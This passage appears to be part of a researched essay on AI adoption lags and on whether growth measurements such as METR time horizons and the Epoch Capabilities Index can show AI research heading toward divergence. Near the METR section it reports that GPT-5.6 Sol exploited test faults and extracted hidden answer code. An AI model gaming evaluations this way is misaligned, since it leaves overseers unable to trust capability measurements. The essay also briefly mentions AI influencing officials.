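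Another obstacle is knowledge that organisations have never written down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to need experience in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, while privacy concerns stop developers from pooling what the systems learn. The AI Futures Project thinks the size of this obstacle depends on how much experience a learner needs. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the decades spent on self-driving cars do not show that learning to drive must take that long. Faster learning would shorten much of the lag, but not the part spent waiting for events. An employee who has never seen the company's annual audit may have to wait a year for one, however quickly they learn.

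Some delays persist even though everyone knows the harm they do. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as an example of how hard institutions can be to reform. They also find that AI often speeds up steps that were not bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made the easy gains. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, accepts their points about slow diffusion where safety matters, though it objects to using them to play down AI's impact. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, agree that regulation could prevent a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, but they think this would generally require lasting global coordination despite strong incentives to use AI and falling training costs.

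### Dividing up the lag

Dividing an adoption lag into its parts makes the disagreement clearer. For the hospital that needs eight years to reorganise its work around AI, the table gives an invented duration for each part and shows what happens if better AI makes the first three parts ten times as fast.

| Part of the adoption lag | Months at first | Months with more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the system to records and equipment | 12 | 1.2 |
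| Training staff and learning the hospital's procedures | 18 | 1.8 |
| Redesigning the work | 30 | 3 |
| Following patients in a trial | 12 | 12 |
| Regulatory approval and insurance | 18 | 18 |
| Agreement among managers and staff | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 96 | 42 |

The lag falls from eight years to three and a half. Even if the first three parts took no time, three years would remain, as in the two-part lag formula, where one part shrinks with better software and the other does not. If the hospital worked through the last three parts, one after another, at the same time as the first three, the lag would be five years at first and three with more capable AI. Even better AI would not shorten it further.

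Some of the delays in the last three rows are easier to shorten than others. If doctors need to know how patients are doing after a year, the trial must last a year. Approval takes as long as the law and the regulator require, and a government can change those requirements within weeks in an emergency or leave them alone for decades. Staff might agree sooner if they had seen AI work well elsewhere. Better AI could help with all three indirectly, by preparing applications or designing trials that need less time, but somebody outside the system must accept the result.

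Greater capability can also lengthen these parts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that complex models are harder to understand, which makes it harder for testers to foresee what might go wrong. A system that does a whole job also raises legal questions that a system that only gives advice does not. A human remote worker can hold a professional licence, sign a contract and answer for negligence in court. An AI system that uses the same keyboard and programs does not have the same legal standing, and courts or legislatures may need years to decide who is responsible for what it does.

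The share of the lag that can shrink differs greatly between kinds of work. A freelance translator who starts to use AI may need no trial, licence or colleague's agreement, so almost the whole lag can shrink. In a nuclear power station, most of it probably cannot. New companies also avoid part of the problem that David found in electrification, since they have no old factory or workflow to replace. As AI became more general, adoption would therefore speed up first in work that people do on computers with little need for permission.

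Work with physical things has a further limit. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of mental labour would raise economic output only about fourfold if machinery, buildings and the level of technology stayed the same. A company that hired a million AI architects would still have to wait for the builders. That wait would remain even if every firm adopted AI immediately.

### When slow adoption slows software research

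None of these lags matters to software-only growth unless the research depends on something from outside the laboratory, such as money from customers, data from users, or permission from a government.

Money matters less in software-only growth than for AI companies today, because the laboratory buys no new chips. It still has to pay for electricity, staff and perhaps rent on its computers. A laboratory with enough money for two years and a generation time of three months can complete eight generations before it needs income from any of them. Investors may then provide more money if they expect customers to follow. Adoption lags would stop the loop only if the money ran out before revenue arrived, although they would have a larger effect on hardware expansion funded by revenue.

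Even there, a delay need not prevent rapid growth. Erdil and Besiroglu study an economy that invests part of its output in more AI workers and machines, with no improvement in technology. They find that it could grow by more than 30% a year, and that delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers would reduce this only slightly. The reduction depends on the length of the delay. In their type of model, ignoring wear and tear, a growth rate of 40% a year without delays falls to about 31% with an average delay of one year and 26% with two. Growth is exponential with or without the delay, so the result is about how fast the economy grows, not whether growth diverges.

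The need for data from real use could make the software loop depend much more on the outside world. *Lab vs. Life* interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as arguing that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because only real use shows what needs fixing. If this held for the skills used in AI research, the adoption lag would become part of the generation time. But AI laboratories use those skills themselves. Their agents can write code, run experiments and see from the results whether an idea worked, so much of AI research resembles chess, which AI can learn without wide deployment, more than driving. Second Thoughts notes that supporters of fast timelines also expect general skills learned this way to carry over to other fields with little further feedback, though nobody has yet shown how far these skills would carry over.

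The need for outside data could prevent divergence even if only part of the loop depended on it. Suppose that some discoveries help research only after customers have used them and sent back data, which always takes at least a week. If the gains from different discoveries multiply, the earlier rule for improvements deployed separately applies: the software level cannot diverge if at least a third of the gains depend on customer data when r is 1.5, or at least a sixth when r is 1.2. This holds even if a laboratory can find everything else instantly, though growth might still be extremely fast because a week is so short.

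Regulatory approval slows the loop only if it is required for the laboratory's internal work. While regulators take eighteen months to approve a medical product, its developer can use the underlying model for research. A law that required approval before a laboratory trained a model, or before it let the model work on its successor, would delay every generation. The AI Futures Project argues that concerns about slow diffusion mostly don't apply inside AI laboratories, which face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI.

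Narayanan and Kapoor also have doubts about progress inside the laboratory, though not mainly because of lags. They cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, based on more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas, so many more automated papers might not bring equally rapid progress. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors in a repeating loop. Laboratories have since automated much of their work, including writing most of the code at Anthropic, but this does not show that the loop can run without people.

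In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published by Asterisk in November 2025, the *AI 2027* group expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to be gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better technical design cannot overcome bottlenecks outside the system. The AI Futures Project replies that superintelligent systems could help remove those bottlenecks, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. They also make an exception for deliberate misuse because, as they wrote in May 2026, an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI.

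## Have adoption lags for AI shortened so far?

Forecasters disagree about whether adoption lags will shrink as AI becomes more general, but newer technologies have spread faster than older ones for two centuries. People and firms have also been quick to start using AI. It is much harder to tell whether they are reaching productive use sooner, because many firms that use AI have not yet seen an effect on their profits.

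### Two centuries of adoption lags

Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008) estimates how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, using data for 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. A country's lag is defined as the time between the invention of a production method and its first use there.

Records rarely show when that first use happened, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from how use grew afterwards. In their model, a country that has just started using a technology gains a lot from each new version, and later versions add less. A steeper growth curve therefore points to a more recent start. For steam and motor ships, they dated the start to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the estimated lag is 25 years for the United States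 and 171 for Nigeria.

The method gave plausible and precise answers for 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology. The average lag was 47 years (45 in the version that Comin and Hobijn published in 2010), and the median was 35. Half of the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster if it was invented ten years later.

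Part of this trend could come from the method. Comin and Hobijn needed more than ten years of data for each case, and their data end in 2003. A technology that appeared in 1983 could hardly show a lag of more than ten years, because countries that took longer were not yet in the sample. But the trend was almost as steep for technologies from before 1950, which this problem affects much less, so at least some of the acceleration is probably real.

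Comin and Hobijn add that the trend cannot continue forever. If lags kept shrinking by 4.3 years per decade, an average lag of 15 years would reach zero for technologies invented 35 years later. Any technology invented after that would have a negative lag, meaning countries would adopt it before it was invented.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this line of work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones and renewable energy. The average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The same caution applies, because nobody could yet have observed a 30-year lag for a technology invented after 2000.

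### First use and intensity of use

By this definition, a country with one telephone has adopted the telephone, so economists also measure how intensively a country uses a technology, for example by the number of telephones per person. Vietnam had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980, so it was 14 years behind in intensity of use.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that over two centuries, rich and poor countries became more alike in how long they took to adopt new technologies, while the gap in how widely they used each one grew. A later version, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink and his co-authors estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, although they see signs that this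 gap is narrowing for post-2000 technologies.

For generative AI, which produces text, images or code, the lag to first use must be close to zero in most countries, because anyone with an internet connection and permission to use the service can try a chatbot on the day of its release. We can infer little about AI's generality from this, because a website with bus timetables would reach people just as quickly. Both run on phones and computers that people already own. Any lag for AI is more likely to show up in how intensively and how productively people use it.

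### How many firms and workers use AI?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until autumn 2025, it asked about use "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the policy organisation EIG. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and accounts, and the share was 17.3%. Most of the jump came from the new wording, so a graph that joined the two series would exaggerate the growth in adoption.

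The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI, as measured by the new question, was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% were already using it.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals and a survey of business executives. The table also includes a result from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper that weights each firm by its number of employees.

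| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | end of 2025 | 18% | Allen |
| The same, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Workers who use it for work daily | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| People who use generative AI outside work | November 2025 | about 50% | Allen |
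| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |

Allen thinks the surveys' results differ mainly because of what each survey counts. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If only those firms used AI, the adoption rate would be 0.9% when counting firms and 56% when weighting them by employees.

However, weighting the Census answers by employees raises the figure only from 18% to 32%, which closes about a quarter of the gap to the executives' 78%. Allen suggests several other explanations for the rest, including that firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that senior managers may feel pressure to report AI as a step towards efficiency.

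None of these shares translates directly into a lag. The Census Bureau counts any kind of AI, and the examples in its original question included machine learning and voice recognition, which some firms used long before chatbots existed, so a firm that answers yes might have adopted a model released last month or ten years ago.

### Why personal use can outrun profit

From 4 May to 8 June, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, the share that had moved AI agents beyond trials in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller organisations, it stayed at 22%.

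Among respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 80% said it made them more productive. But only 37% of all respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% reported a large effect, which McKinsey defines as AI contributing at least 5% of those earnings and having an impact the respondent considered significant.

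Both results can be true. Suppose AI cuts the time an analyst spends on a weekly report from six hours to two. She is right to say that it has made her more productive. Her employer gains if she spends the other four hours on work that earns or saves money. But if she spends them checking reports her colleagues wrote with AI, and the managers still wait for Friday's meeting to read hers, the employer has paid for a new tool and earns no more than before.

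One person can decide to start using a chatbot, but profits usually depend on several people changing what they do. The organisations that reported large effects were more likely to have redesigned their workflows, which fits the history of electrification. But redesign may not have caused the gains, since successful companies may have more money and attention to spare for it. The survey also relies on respondents' opinions about what caused their employer's profits, and many of them may not know.

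The flat 37% also doesn't show how long the lag will be. If a firm has used chatbots since mid-2023 with no effect on profit, its lag is at least three years. The lag may be about to end, or the firm's use of AI may never raise profit. A survey taken now cannot distinguish between these cases.

### Ten months at one software company

Usage logs can show which steps take time after a firm adopts AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double engineering productivity, measured as monthly pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main product.

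The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so He et al. could compare each developer's output before and after first use, relative to coworkers whose use did not change that month. This controls for lasting differences between developers, which matters because early adopters were already much more productive.

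The company reached its target in the tenth month. Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Very little changed on the date of the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began to use AI, then kept climbing to about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and twice that level after nine.

A study that lasted a few weeks would have found only the first 12%. He and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies, whose results range from a 19% slowdown to a 56% speed-up. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. The gap resembles the advantage of a new factory over one built around a steam engine, although the newer repositories also used more modern programming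 languages.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and those with more to do may have used it more. He and colleagues prefer an estimate of a 46% increase in output, which excludes changes that affected the whole company in a given month. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

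The researchers also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. But more code is not necessarily more useful, and the study did not measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

### Where the queue formed

The number of pull requests at the company more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only 50%, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. A pull request written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than a similar one written by the same developer without AI.

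The company dealt with the queue mainly by letting more pull requests skip human review. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. As the work grew, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests with at least one written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

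The effect on waiting times is clearest among the slowest pull requests. Before the increase in volume, one in ten pull requests with a commented human review took longer than about 63 hours from start to finish. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times improved because fewer changes received such a review. AI laboratories face the same choice about human review, and this company's experience shows how quickly an organisation under pressure to produce more can reduce it.

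He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were not unusually busy repairing code they had written with AI. But these rough measures would miss a defect nobody had noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

The company is also close to a best case. It sold software with AI features, did not limit spending on AI tools, and had many new repositories. Monthly spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. AI is unusually capable at software development, yet the company still took most of a year to double an intermediate measure of output.

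### More code but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work closer to the point where it reaches customers. They combined public records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on how more than 100,000 developers used AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, which reduced the risk that the comparison group was already using AI privately.

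The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete an assigned task on their own. Its main results are for developers who used all three.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
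| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% increase in commits thus led to a 30% increase in releases, the finished versions that users can install. Developers may mainly notice the increases at the top of the table. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day.

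Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people's work at the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate that AI output and human effort are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code was useless without more human effort. Suppose that code and human effort count equally at one stage and that human effort stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the code raises the stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more.

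They looked for effects on users in four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications had grown since mid-2025, sharply in the App Store and the Chrome Web Store but hardly at all on SourceForge. However, total use of new applications in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Either the extra applications were poor or people had not yet discovered them, and the data were not enough to tell which.

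If users take a year to find good applications, the shortfall is an adoption lag and the missing benefit will eventually arrive, but if nobody wants the applications, it never will. The gap between commits and releases is similarly ambiguous, because it could close once teams reorganise their reviews or remain for as long as people do the reviews.

The study also has limits. It relies mostly on public code, so it leaves out the internal software that many companies run on, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. The developers chose their tools themselves, although their activity had not been rising faster than the comparison group's before they adopted the tools.

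### Did more capable systems spread faster?

Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers added interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents as well. These figures measure how much developers gained after adopting a tool, not whether they took less time to adopt the newer tools or put them to good use. People who adopted agents had often practised on autocomplete first, which could have shortened the time they needed to put agents to good use even if agents were no easier to learn.

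Code autocomplete spread fast without being very general. GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), a study led by Simone Daniotti, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions to Python projects. By the end of 2024, American developers were writing about a third of their new functions with AI, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. A likely reason for the fast spread is that Copilot worked inside the editor developers already had open.

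The same study found that less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. A survey that counted only users would therefore have ranked the less experienced group higher, even though its use of AI was less productive.

Agents have spread even faster in some places. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% in under a year. The rise was steepest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A more capable model may have shortened the lag, but the company had also set its target, paid for unlimited use and given developers months of practice. When He and colleagues tested for effects of particular model releases, a made-up release in August 2025 appeared to raise output by as much as the real ones. They concluded that their data could not separate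 the effect of better models from everything else that was changing.

Comparisons between firms are no clearer. In McKinsey's survey, only large organisations increased their use of agents, although small ones with few engineers might be expected to benefit most if agents needed little preparation. Cost might explain this, since about a fifth of respondents said AI's operating costs limited their use of it. About 20% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents across the enterprise, compared with 47% for chatbots. Chatbots are less able to work alone, but they are older and simpler to buy.

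Allen reports that about 63% of workers in finance and 62% in professional services used generative AI for work in November 2025. This fits the expectation that people adopt AI first for work they do on computers. But among the large industries he compares, use grew fastest in manufacturing, by 58% in a year. These figures don't measure how long a worker or firm took to go from first use to higher output.

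None of these studies separates the effect of generality from the effects of price, marketing and ease of use. A large company could come closer by randomly assigning teams an older or a newer model, with the same interface, training and budget, and recording how many weeks each team took to raise its finished output by, say, 20%. The teams would need to be new to both models, because staff who have spent a year with one AI system may learn the next one quickly however general it is.

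## Can measurements show whether growth is heading for divergence?

AI capability is easier to track than adoption because researchers can give each new model the same tests. Accelerating results on those tests don't show that progress is heading for divergence, because they fit some curves that diverge and others that never do. Some of the acceleration may also come from the scale researchers chose for measuring capability.

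### Two ways for growth to speed up

Suppose the software level A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Ord uses this example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* because a forecaster could easily mistake the pattern for hyperbolic growth. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A reaches about 310 times its starting level after one year and 81 million times after two. This growth is super-exponential, but it never diverges, because A goes through only finitely many monthly increases, each of them finite, before any given date.

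On a hyperbola, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before divergence, so 1 divided by the growth rate falls by the same amount each month and reaches zero at that point. The table compares a hyperbola with Ord's pattern, using the growth rate at the start of each month.

| Month | Ord's pattern | 1 ÷ growth rate | Hyperbola | 1 ÷ growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 10 |
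| 2 | 20% | 5 | 12.5% | 8 |
| 3 | 30% | 3.3 | 16.7% | 6 |
| 4 | 40% | 2.5 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.7 | infinite | 0 |

For the first four months, Ord's pattern looks at least as explosive as the hyperbola. A forecaster could tell them apart by plotting 1 divided by the growth rate, which gives a straight line only for the hyperbola. But even a straight line would not show whether growth will keep following the hyperbola.

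### Doubling time and generation time

Evidence from a falling doubling time has the same weakness, because the doubling time can fall either when loops get shorter or when each loop adds more. The two hypothetical laboratories below have the same doubling time in each loop.

| Loop | Fixed loops: length | Doublings | Shrinking loops: length | Doublings | Doubling time at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
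| 1 | 3 months | 1 | 3 months | 1 | 3 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 2 | 6.5 weeks | 1 | 6.5 weeks |
| 3 | 3 months | 4 | 23 days | 1 | 23 days |
| 4 | 3 months | 8 | 11 days | 1 | 11 days |

If both patterns continue, software at the laboratory with shrinking loops diverges at the end of month six. At the laboratory with fixed loops, software reaches about 33,000 times its starting level after a year and remains finite on every later date, although its doubling time also falls towards zero. Both laboratories could accurately report that their software now doubles every 11 days instead of every three months.

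### Measurements cover only part of the curve

Whether A diverges depends on how long it takes to rise through every level, including levels nobody has reached. In the earlier worked example, progress is proportional to A^1.2 and A diverges after about 3.6 years. Suppose researchers measure this rule perfectly while A rises a thousandfold, which takes 2.7 years. Their data still wouldn't show whether the rule holds at higher levels. If it does, A diverges eleven months later. If the growth rate instead stops rising at that point, A doubles every 46 days from then on and never diverges.

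Slowing growth does not rule out divergence either. Suppose progress starts at the same speed but is proportional to A^0.8. A takes almost eleven years to rise a thousandfold, and its doubling time lengthens from six months to two years. If a discovery then changes the exponent to 1.2, A diverges about 14 years later.

Measured returns give a definite answer only if researchers assume a form for the whole curve, such as the same power of A at every level. Researchers need this assumption to draw conclusions about divergence from the estimates of r for chess programs and other software. Ord would still count an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the elasticity has been changing and how far the generation time can fall.

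Even if the curve does follow a single power of A, a small error in the estimated exponent can change the conclusion when the exponent is close to 1. At exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and A never diverges. An exponent of 1.02 does lead to divergence, but the growth rate rises by only 15% while A grows a thousandfold. Researchers would have to detect that rise in data where the noise is usually much larger.

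### Self-amplification can be hard to see

Burtsev asks only whether small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, which they do when his reproduction number R is above 1. If R were 1.05 and the other values matched the earlier example with a half-year lag, a small lead in the logarithm of A would take about 32 years to double. If R were 0.95, the lead would take about as long to halve. Over two or three years, a graph of capability would look almost the same in both cases, although only the first loop is self-amplifying.

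Burtsev's simulations also show that feedback can speed up AI progress without amplifying itself. They start in 2026 and define artificial general intelligence as the point halfway to the limit of the current approach to AI. Without feedback, AI reaches that point in 24 years. With feedback too weak for R ever to exceed 1, it takes about 21. In another simulation, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before the halfway point, but AI still reaches it in 13 years because the earlier progress isn't lost. Burtsev chose the simulations' input values to illustrate the possibilities, and nobody has measured them.

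Progress can also be fast for reasons outside the loop. Buying many more computers speeds up a laboratory's research but leaves R unchanged in Burtsev's basic model. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined two questions about speed: whether the model would dramatically accelerate the company's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR later claimed in a study that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. A constant twofold speed-up would halve every doubling time without making later doublings shorter than earlier ones.

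To find out whether the loop is amplifying itself, Burtsev would measure how much each gain in research ability contributes to the next. He thinks a change in this number might be detectable before the most visible acceleration.

### An infinity can depend on the scale

To put numbers on Ord's example of the average time between mistakes, suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 10% of its working hours and this error rate falls by two percentage points a month. Its average time between mistakes rises from 10 hours to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, then becomes infinite in the sixth month. Progress is hyperbolic by this measure, even though the system's accuracy has risen in equal steps from 90% to 100%.

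Taking logarithms does not remove an infinity in this way, because if A becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. Ord finds that growth which diverges on one scale also diverges on the other. Growth can, however, be exponential on one scale and not on the other. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of a player's strength, so a program whose rating rises by 100 points a year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent.

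A logarithmic scale can also make divergence very hard to notice. In the four-year hyperbola introduced at the beginning, A reaches about a million just two minutes before it becomes infinite. By then it has doubled only 20 times, so its base-2 logarithm is only 20.

A measure can also miss the kind of ability that is improving. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Algorithms could become more efficient at an accelerating rate while broad capabilities improved steadily, for example because developers lacked training data for them. A score based mainly on coding might then rise much faster than a score based on managing a company.

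### METR's time horizons

METR gives AI agents a set of software tasks and compares the results with how long human experts take. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a curve for each model that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance is one half.

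Ord compares this horizon to an average time between failures. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, it completes half of 69-hour tasks. At 0.5%, its horizon is twice as long, and at zero it is infinite. An agent with an infinite horizon could do tasks of this kind at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and it might need far more computing power than a better system. Ord also doubts that a longer horizon would by itself shorten generation times much, because the horizon measures duration, not speed.

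Horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024, according to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Growth has clearly accelerated, but two successive exponentials would fit this pattern. The post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. If that is right, some of the acceleration came from expanding a new kind of training, and spending on it cannot grow faster than the total budget forever.

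The newest points on METR's graph are the least certain. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If the horizon doubles every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

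Cheating can widen the range further. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests and, in one task, extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the model's result depended heavily on how these attempts were treated. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives a range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, and METR considered none of these figures reliable.

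Only five of the 228 tasks in that test suite were meant to take people 16 hours or more. METR could therefore put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours" but could not say how much longer it was. A shortage of long tasks like this could hide an acceleration or a slowdown in the horizon's growth.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse when a task requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that a program can check may therefore be a poor guide to progress on tasks such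 as choosing a research direction.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation over many orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it rises by 6.5 points each time training computation grows 2.7-fold, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. If developers multiply their effective computing power by the same factor every year, the index rises by the same number of points every year.

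The 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 on Epoch's index took less than a year and a half, or roughly a point a month. At that rate, the index rises about four points in the four months it takes METR's horizon to double. The same progress therefore looks linear on Epoch's scale and exponential in METR's hours. If horizons began to double faster, the line on Epoch's index would bend upwards.

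The size of a point on the index is a convention. If Epoch halved it, a given improvement in algorithms would raise the index by twice as many points, but each point would represent half the gain in research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues' test for acceleration multiplies these two effects, so its result would not change.

Like METR's horizon, the index needs tests that are hard enough. Once the best models solve nearly everything in them, a small difference in score could reflect a large difference in ability or none. The choice of tests also matters when models are close. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch's index but is three points behind on the index from Artificial Analysis, another firm that compares models.

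### What loop times can show

Capability scores don't measure the length of the loop, which a laboratory could record directly. Suppose its first five loops take 180, 144, 115, 93 and 75 days, and each doubles A. These times fit both a path on which every loop is 20% shorter than the last and a path on which ten days of each loop never shrink while the rest falls by 21.5% each time.

| Loop | Recorded days | Each loop 20% shorter | Ten-day floor |
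|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 144 | 144 | 143 |
| 3 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| 4 | 93 | 92 | 92 |
| 5 | 75 | 74 | 75 |
| 6 | – | 59 | 61 |
| 10 | – | 24 | 29 |
| 15 | – | 8 | 16 |
| 20 | – | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| Total time for all loops | – | 900 days | infinite |

If every loop is 20% shorter than the one before, A diverges on day 900. With the ten-day floor, the laboratory has completed 13 loops by then, and A is about 8,000 times its starting level. The tenth loop is probably the first to show a clear difference, because it takes 24 days without the floor and 29 with it. If A is heading for divergence, only about three months remain when that loop ends.

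The percentage by which each loop is shorter than the last gives a better warning than loop length. With the floor, this reduction falls from about 20% at first to 15% by the tenth loop and 9% by the fifteenth. But a steady 20% would not rule out a floor. A completed loop of 24 days shows that any floor is no higher than 24 days, but it could still be a week or an hour. Loop lengths that level off may also start falling again, since a laboratory might find a way to skip the step that was delaying it.

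Records of each stage can reveal a floor sooner. Suppose human review took ten days in both the first loop and the fifth, while everything else fell from 170 days to 65. After five loops, the laboratory would have good reason to expect a ten-day floor, unless it planned to change the review.

A public competition to speed up the training of a small language model shows how much the slowest stage matters. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training run from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that fail. Halving the run again would save less than a minute per attempt, so shortening the whole cycle of inventing and testing now depends mainly on finding good ideas faster.

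METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve the same program. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made it about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR used the results to estimate the largest budget at which an AI agent is still cheaper than people, and the estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. To find out whether agents also shorten the loop, METR would have to compare how many hours agents and the human contributors take to reach the same improvement.
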